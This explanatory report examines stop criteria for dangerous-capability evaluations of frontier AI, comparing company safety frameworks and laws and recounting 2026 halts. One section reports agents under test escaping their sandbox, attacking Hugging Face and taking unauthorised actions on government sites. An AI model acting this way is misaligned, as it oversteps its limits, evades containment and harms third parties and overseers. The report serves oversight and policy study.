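# Prespecified stop criteria for dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI

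## What is a stop criterion, and what is gained by fixing it before the results?

A stop criterion is a rule, written before anyone knows a test's results, that specifies which result will halt a piece of work. Here the work is developing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which only a few companies train (frontier developers). These companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid unaided. A bad result can lead the developer to stop training the model, stop using it internally, or withhold it from the public (a halting decision).

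Twelve AI companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These policies name capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards or a halt. Naming a threshold is easier than specifying which score on which test would show that a model has reached it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that companies commit to halting in principle but define their thresholds loosely and generally do not specify the evaluations that would detect a breach.

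### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, images and sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still largely unrefined.

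In post-training, engineers then train the model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. A growing share of recent gains in ability has come from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which anyone with access can test like a finished model. Later, the developer connects the model to tools such as web access, lets its own staff use it, and releases it, either as a service it can switch off or as downloadable weights it cannot recall. The developer continues to update the model after release.

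Testing runs through the whole of this. During post-training, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. For dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, describes three common methods:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. It takes days.
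- A bottleneck assessment checks for one skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory technique. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold.
- A threat simulation has people carry out a harmless stand-in for a whole attack, some with the model and some without, and measures the difference. It costs so much that developers may not be able to run one for every model.

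Benchmarks that need few resources can run continuously during training and flag an unexpected jump in capability, but thorough evaluations tend to happen near the end of development. Developers therefore often get the best evidence when the model is almost finished and the launch is close, which is an awkward time to start discussing what would count as too dangerous.

### Training, internal use and release

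A developer can halt research, internal deployment or external deployment, and halting one leaves the others running. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI's account of its own safeguards, uses the same division. OpenAI halted the first two during 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused access to a new model after staff given limited use of it saw failures that earlier evaluations had missed. In August the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

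Withholding release makes sense when the danger comes from the public. An amateur who wants help with a weapon needs access to the model, so a developer can deal with that risk shortly before launch. Other dangers can arise without a release. The Frontier Model Forum lists models that take unanticipated actions on their own even in a controlled setting, models that can deceive the people testing them, and abilities so useful to a sophisticated adversary that it would steal the weights during training. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) had already warned that even possessing some models may be dangerous, because a developer may be unable to secure them.

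OpenAI's policy partly reflects this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Yet a rule that applies only at the dangerous level can still come too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects to such a commitment because a model with critical abilities and insufficient safeguards could exist for some time before a test detected those abilities. The usual answer is a lower, early-warning threshold, so that the developer acts before the model reaches the dangerous level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued for another way to move the decision earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing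 any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### The six parts of a complete criterion

An invented case shows what a usable rule has to contain. A developer fears that its next model could break into corporate networks without human help. It builds 40 simulated networks, and before training starts its leadership signs this:

*If any checkpoint, with its safety refusals removed and with ten attempts at each network, takes full control of 12 or more of the 40 networks, the head of security will stop the training run within one day. Training may resume only when an outside firm has confirmed that the weights are secure against theft by a state.*

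The rule specifies what is measured (unaided takeover of networks), how it is measured (no refusals, ten attempts), the threshold (12 of 40), the action (training stops within a day), who decides (the head of security) and what allows work to resume (the outside confirmation). If any of these is left out, part of the decision is still open when the results arrive.

If the rule mentioned only "dangerous cyber capability", without naming a test, one team would cite the simulated break-ins and another would cite a multiple-choice exam on computer security. Some people would then argue for using whichever result was less alarming.

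The testing method can determine whether a model exceeds the limit. Suppose the model has a one in ten chance of succeeding on each attempt at any network, and that the attempts are independent. With one attempt per network, the evaluators should expect it to take about 4 of the 40. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success on a given network is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the expected total is 26. Changing the number of attempts therefore moves the same model from far below the limit to far above it. The number of attempts is part of elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into bringing out everything a model can do. If a stop criterion doesn't specify the elicitation method, the evaluators' later choices can still determine the result.

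If a stop criterion has no numerical threshold, a score of 13 will alarm people who expected 5 and reassure people who feared 30. If it doesn't specify an action, "additional measures" may turn out to be a filter on public users, which does nothing to prevent theft of the model. If it doesn't name who decides, the evaluators wait for the leadership, the leadership waits for a recommendation, and training continues by default. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this last problem, where responsibility is spread across teams and nobody is accountable.

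Developers most easily forget to state the condition for resuming. A pause without one will end when somebody loses patience, or when engineers have made small changes to the model and retested it until a checkpoint scores 11. People are also more reluctant to begin a pause when they don't know what would end it.

Real thresholds usually supply the first part and some of the others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as covering a model that, given suitable tools and access, can without human direction find unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-protected systems through them. This is a substantial description of what to look for, but somebody still has to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones count as well protected. A good check, proposed by the UK government in 2023, is that a threshold should rest on specific observations,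 so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. The government added that no predefined set of tests was likely to catch every risk, so developers should also heed surprising findings from outside the set.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The figure of 12 networks is a capability threshold, which describes what the model can do. Choosing 12 rather than 20 has to be justified by the potential harm, because harm is what people care about. A limit on harm is a risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept.

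Other industries set limits on tolerable risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers use similar limits to choose their capability thresholds. A developer would first state the tolerable risk, then identify the ways a model could lead to harm, and then find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

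In the invented case, the calculation might go as follows, with numbers that are also invented. The developer will tolerate a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. It estimates that 50 groups a year would attempt one, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding today, and that a model able to take 12 networks would raise this to 3 in 100,000. The increase is then roughly 50 × 2/100,000, or 0.1 percentage points, so the limit should be 12 networks. But nobody knows whether 50 or 500 groups would try, and with 500 the increase would be a full percentage point, ten times what the developer said it would accept.

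For this reason, Koessler and colleagues do not let risk thresholds alone determine decisions. Past incidents provide little data, rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. Capability tests have problems too, but their results are much more reliable. The paper therefore recommends that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. It treats a third measure, training compute, as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. A stop criterion for present-day models will thus specify a capability, and a good one will include the risk reasoning behind its number so that others can dispute it.

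### Why the order matters

When the leadership in the earlier example signed the rule, the losses from stopping and the harm from continuing were both hypothetical. If the model then takes 13 of the 40 networks, the leadership knows when it would have to stop and what it would lose: the use of its chips, its launch date, and perhaps its chance to launch before a rival. The harm is still a probability, and it would fall mostly on strangers.

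Somebody notices that two of the networks had a configuration error and proposes leaving them out, which lowers the score to 11. Somebody else argues that the threshold of 12 was always too cautious. A third person finds that the model exploited a quirk of the simulator. Any of them may be right, and none of them need be lying. But if the model had scored 11 to begin with, nobody would have looked for the faulty networks. Because people scrutinize only the unwelcome result, the errors they find and correct all favor the result they wanted.

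Slicing and reanalysing data until significant effects appear is a well-known problem in science, called p-hacking after the p-value that researchers use to judge statistical significance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of the food researcher Brian Wansink, whose laboratory did this and ended up with eighteen retracted papers. The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypothesis, method and analysis before the data exist.

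Experiments on AI models leave unusual room for such choices, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She ran the test under 2,430 defensible combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect, all from defensible experiments.

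Her researchers would be looking for an effect, whereas a developer testing for dangerous capabilities would usually prefer to find none, which is easier to arrange. A clumsy prompt, too few attempts or a missing tool will each lower the score, and a low score looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or the evaluators failed to bring it out. The risk is false clearance, which means concluding that a model is below a threshold when it is not.

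Writing the rule down is of little use if the team has already seen how the model performs. Once a language model exists, anyone with access can try out the analysis privately and "preregister" afterwards. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a procedure before the model it will test is released. They tried this with 11 configurations and 20 models on two tasks where the true effect was zero. When a configuration had produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other, so about a quarter of the false findings recurred. Even so, the result fairly clearly favors fixing the criterion before the training run produces the checkpoint, rather than just before the official test.

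The commitment also has to cover the wording of the criteria. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), for example, recorded its predictions, every pass/fail criterion, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging answers in a single file before generating any production data, on the grounds that criteria in ordinary language are easy to reword.

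Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set beforehand keeps companies from deciding in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, but they concede that it also gives companies a motive to produce low risk estimates. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that preregistration can prevent confirmation bias and retroactive changes to the criteria, but notes that evaluators often discover flaws in a new test only by running it, so a fixed plan may sometimes be undesirable. In the invented case, for example, the networks might really have been faulty.

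Clinical trials offer the most developed precedent for handling these pressures. A company with a great deal of money at stake tests a drug that may help or harm. In many large trials, the organisers write down beforehand what interim result would justify stopping, and an independent committee reviews the data as they accumulate. Trial registration is also long established. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and, as Vaccaro notes, now holds more than half a million entries. The main limit of the comparison is that a model changes between tests, whereas a trial compares two groups of patients on a fixed treatment, so that each new patient adds evidence on a single question. A developer who examines three checkpoints has studied three different objects once each and cannot simply pool the results. Even a model whose weights no longer change can gain ability after release,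 as users find better prompts and tools, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating a test result as valid for a limited time. Developers therefore have to specify in a stop criterion which checkpoints it covers and when they must test again.

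## What have developers and lawmakers already committed to?

No company policy in force in December 2026 publishes a test score at which the company must stop work. The policies describe dangerous abilities, and some attach figures to them, but the developer decides whether a model has reached them. The main texts are:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8.
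- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last updated in April 2025.
- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025.

OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the plan in August, after the company's unreleased model Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI said it was also working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before starting reinforcement learning runs. The April 2025 version applies until OpenAI replaces it.

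| Policy | What the company assesses | Is there a number? | What follows a crossing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Help with chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by models in high-stakes settings; automated research | For automated research only: a doubled rate of progress, or replacement of research staff at up to five times the cost | Safeguards planned for that level and a published risk analysis; no automatic halt | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case the board and trust must also approve |
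| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, at High and Critical levels | For Critical self-improvement: a new model generation in one-fifth of the 2024 time | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee |
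| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Test levels set in advance, but not published in the framework | No release while the remaining risk is above the acceptable level | As above; the board of OpenAI's Irish company has oversight for EU purposes |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | No published test scores | A response plan, and a safety case before wide release | An internal governance body |

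### How precise are the thresholds?

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. In the first, a model with suitable tools finds and builds working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In the second, the model devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI gives no number for either. The second doesn't require many targets, so a couple of successful attacks might be enough.

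The top cyber tier of the *Frontier Governance Framework* has nearly the same wording, although OpenAI describes these tiers as measurable. The numbers are set separately, as performance levels on a set of repeatable tests. OpenAI fixes these levels in advance and compares the test results with them before a release. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier, but a high one doesn't establish that it has. The company also considers attacks by expert testers, outside consultations and expensive third-party evaluations. Its conclusion reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

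OpenAI thus sets numerical cutoffs before it knows the results, but uses them to decide when to look more closely. The framework doesn't include these numbers, so a reader can't use it to check whether a model crossed one or whether the company changed one between models. Some of OpenAI's other rules lean towards caution. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

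The figures that companies do publish mostly concern AI research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a large acceleration in AI progress. To meet the second test, a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, must take one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and that pace must last for several months. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would have built about three more generations in the meantime.

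There are also two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One is that its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would meet the threshold.

The other route is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, a year at double the rate would bring roughly 9 × 9, or 81 times. The company compares the new rate both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must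 also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will probably lead to still greater acceleration.

The doubling is an exact figure, but applying it requires estimates of how much "aggregate capabilities" have improved, how fast they would have improved anyway, and why they sped up. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that the doubling applied to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). In July it specified that the second route does not apply if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate is constant or slowing. A laboratory that had automated much of its research but was running short of chips could therefore stay below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its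 changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The definition also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. Anyone tying a halt to this threshold would have to decide which of the two should trigger the halt.

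Anthropic defines its weapons thresholds by whom a model could help, rather than by test scores. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. These descriptions make the concern concrete, but they don't specify which experiment would show that a model has reached either threshold.

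Anthropic used to specify more of its testing in advance. Its first policy, from 2023, called for evaluators to spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation and to keep a sixfold safety margin before a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

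When Anthropic made the 2024 change, it also reported where it had fallen short of the old rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as letting the model try several times, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. But the lapses were visible only because the old rules were specific, whereas a requirement to show that a model is "sufficiently far" from danger sets no deadline or numerical margin to check against.

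Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" are also defined mostly in prose. One covers a model that could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company also uses early-warning "alert thresholds", but its framework doesn't include scores for them.

### What happens after a crossing, and who decides?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest halting rule. When a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule includes an action and a condition for resuming, two of the parts a usable criterion needs. Read literally, the condition requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during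 development, so the sensible reading is that OpenAI must also put them in place. Under either reading, OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it.

Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The halting rule was hypothetical until September 1, 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

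Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above the acceptable level. If the company accepts the risk, it records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold, which helps later reviewers see when to reopen the decision. The framework mostly covers models OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

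At OpenAI, the leadership makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen and recommends safeguards, which the leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

Anthropic attaches planned safeguards to each of its thresholds. A model that could help an amateur make a known kind of weapon needs filters against misuse, controls on who may bypass them, and protection against theft. For automated research, the company promises ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and published risk reports reviewed by at least one independent outside party. Anthropic also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated-research threshold, for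 example, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

None of Anthropic's thresholds triggers an automatic halt. The company dropped its promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now commits to delays only in situations that depend on what its competitors are doing, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

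Anthropic instead relies mainly on a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. In it, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board.

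The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when a decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This extra check makes sense because a company can make that argument about almost any model once its rivals' models are nearly as capable. But a report that wrongly concludes that the absolute risk is low needs only two signatures.

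The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves these changes after consulting the trust. The same two people can therefore judge a model against a threshold and propose moving that threshold. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

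Neither company's policy gives outsiders a veto. Anthropic's full external review begins after the executives have approved the report, although the company hopes in future to have it finished before the board and trust review. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside input. Both companies have recently gone further in practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

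### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of such policies. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and how it governs that process.

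SaferAI's scores for the twelve frameworks ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 52%. Commitments to pause development were among the weakest areas. Companies generally did not specify the capability at which they would pause or put numbers on the risk they would tolerate.

These scores measure only what companies have written, so a company could score well while ignoring its policy, or badly despite testing carefully. The study also came out before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework, so its totals don't apply to the current texts. The newer documents still have weak stopping commitments. Anthropic's has fewer firm ones than the version SaferAI read, and OpenAI's adds a rule about release but doesn't name a capability at which training must pause.

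### What does the law require?

The strongest legal rules are in the EU, where the AI Act has placed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

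The Code requires a signatory to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must explain in advance how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk and, where necessary, withhold, restrict or recall the model. The Code also requires evaluations by qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed or the signatory has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

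The company must therefore set the threshold before it has the result, and must not proceed if the result is bad. But the company also chooses the tiers and judges the evidence. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of how it does this, shows how much discretion the Code leaves. The top cyber tier still depends on the word "many", and OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a regulator could order a halt in Europe even if nobody had set a numerical threshold beforehand.

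California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it uses third parties to assess both. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluation or set the thresholds.

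SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that the framework rules cover. A developer that published a numerical stop criterion and then ignored it would be breaking the law, but it could change the criterion if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break and the penalty applies only to broken promises.

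The legal texts widen the range of disasters companies must consider. OpenAI's governance framework includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law drops the prohibition and largely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation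 and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't set a capability threshold or require external evaluation before release.

None of these three laws requires a developer to stop at a stated number. Their main technical thresholds are for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the two American state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds determine which models and companies the rules cover, which is the limited role that Koessler and colleagues recommended for compute.

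The American federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it again, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It would enable more people to notice a dangerous result, but it leaves each company to decide how to respond.

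Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, measures to pace frontier development, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. A speed limit would require much the same measurement of progress that Anthropic has had to redefine twice this year. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

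## What happened when models came near the thresholds in 2026?

OpenAI halted or held back work on its models at least five times between July and September 2026. Only one of these halts, the delay of Astra, began with a test result near a capability threshold in a published policy. OpenAI eventually rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The other halts followed failures or worries for which the company cited no stop criterion. Anthropic had two episodes, in August and November, and neither led to a halt.

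### July: agents under test attack Hugging Face

The smallest halt, the pause in staff access to a model trained for long tasks, became public on July 20. OpenAI explained that a model gets more chances to take an unwanted action when it persists for longer. The company then used the failures staff had seen to build new evaluations.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that a far more serious problem was discovered the same day. Thousands of OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that work through tasks using software tools) had escaped from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them during testing. Hundreds of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI moved to shut them down. It has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions online, some of which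 affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

An earlier sign came on July 4, when an internal service that the agents were misusing became unstable and stopped, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). By Kahn's dating, OpenAI found the attack on Hugging Face 15 days after that.

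A capability threshold would probably not have prevented any of this. Most of the activity came from a research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical for cybersecurity. Under the company's policy, a High rating calls for safeguards before release, but OpenAI never planned to release the research model. Its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack. Internally, OpenAI mainly monitored staff use of frontier models and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not extended monitoring to every run that used tools.

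The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, so the test itself was the dangerous activity. To find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, evaluators have to let it try to hack, often without the safeguards in the version customers use. A stop criterion that covers only the final score does not cover the hours or days when the model is attempting the tasks.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes how the company paused the use of frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely restart.

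OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of the training for Astra. It disclosed this pause in the August 18 statement, but Kahn places the pause in late July. The attack on Hugging Face must have prompted it, because OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until August. During the two weeks, the company strengthened its research environments, tested them for weaknesses by attacking them (red-teaming), and extended its monitoring. It did not cite a score or external approval as the condition for resuming.

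The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation of the incident, and two outside organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, issued their own reports. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, after the two-week pause had ended, and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### August: OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without naming the person or committee that reached the conclusion.

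Slowing Astra was the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to applying a stop criterion. It had published the threshold before it saw the results, and its policy tied an action to reaching it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI acted slightly earlier than its written rule required, because the rule applies when a model "reaches" the threshold, and in August the company knew only that Astra might have done so.

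OpenAI paused only the internal activities with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, although the rule describes halting all further development. On August 18, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move into the stricter environments, with safety and alignment work due to move first.

A partial halt is defensible because the rule is meant to ensure that development happens under adequate protection, and some of Astra's development already did. But OpenAI was still defining the requirements in those weeks, and a developer that writes the standard during a pause has considerable control over how long the pause lasts.

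OpenAI would not have had to pause any work on Astra if all of it had already met the stricter standard. An early-warning threshold below Critical, with its own security requirements, could have led OpenAI to move that work into safer environments sooner.

OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, as part of a general slowdown that it attributed to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs to see how the models behaved, test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would stay within their instructions. These were sensible checks, but OpenAI did not publish how much evidence would be enough to start the large run.

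OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their output. It restarted the large run on August 28, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, and announced the restart four days later. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

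### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

On September 1, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In the same statement, it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

The evidence for the Critical rating came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less output, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke through a hardened browser's defenses and gained full control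 of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The first route to Critical requires attacks on "many" systems, but the published examples cover only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI may have relied on further tests, or on the second route, which has no such requirement. In either case, it chose the more cautious reading of its threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that the published examples did not amount to "many" systems.

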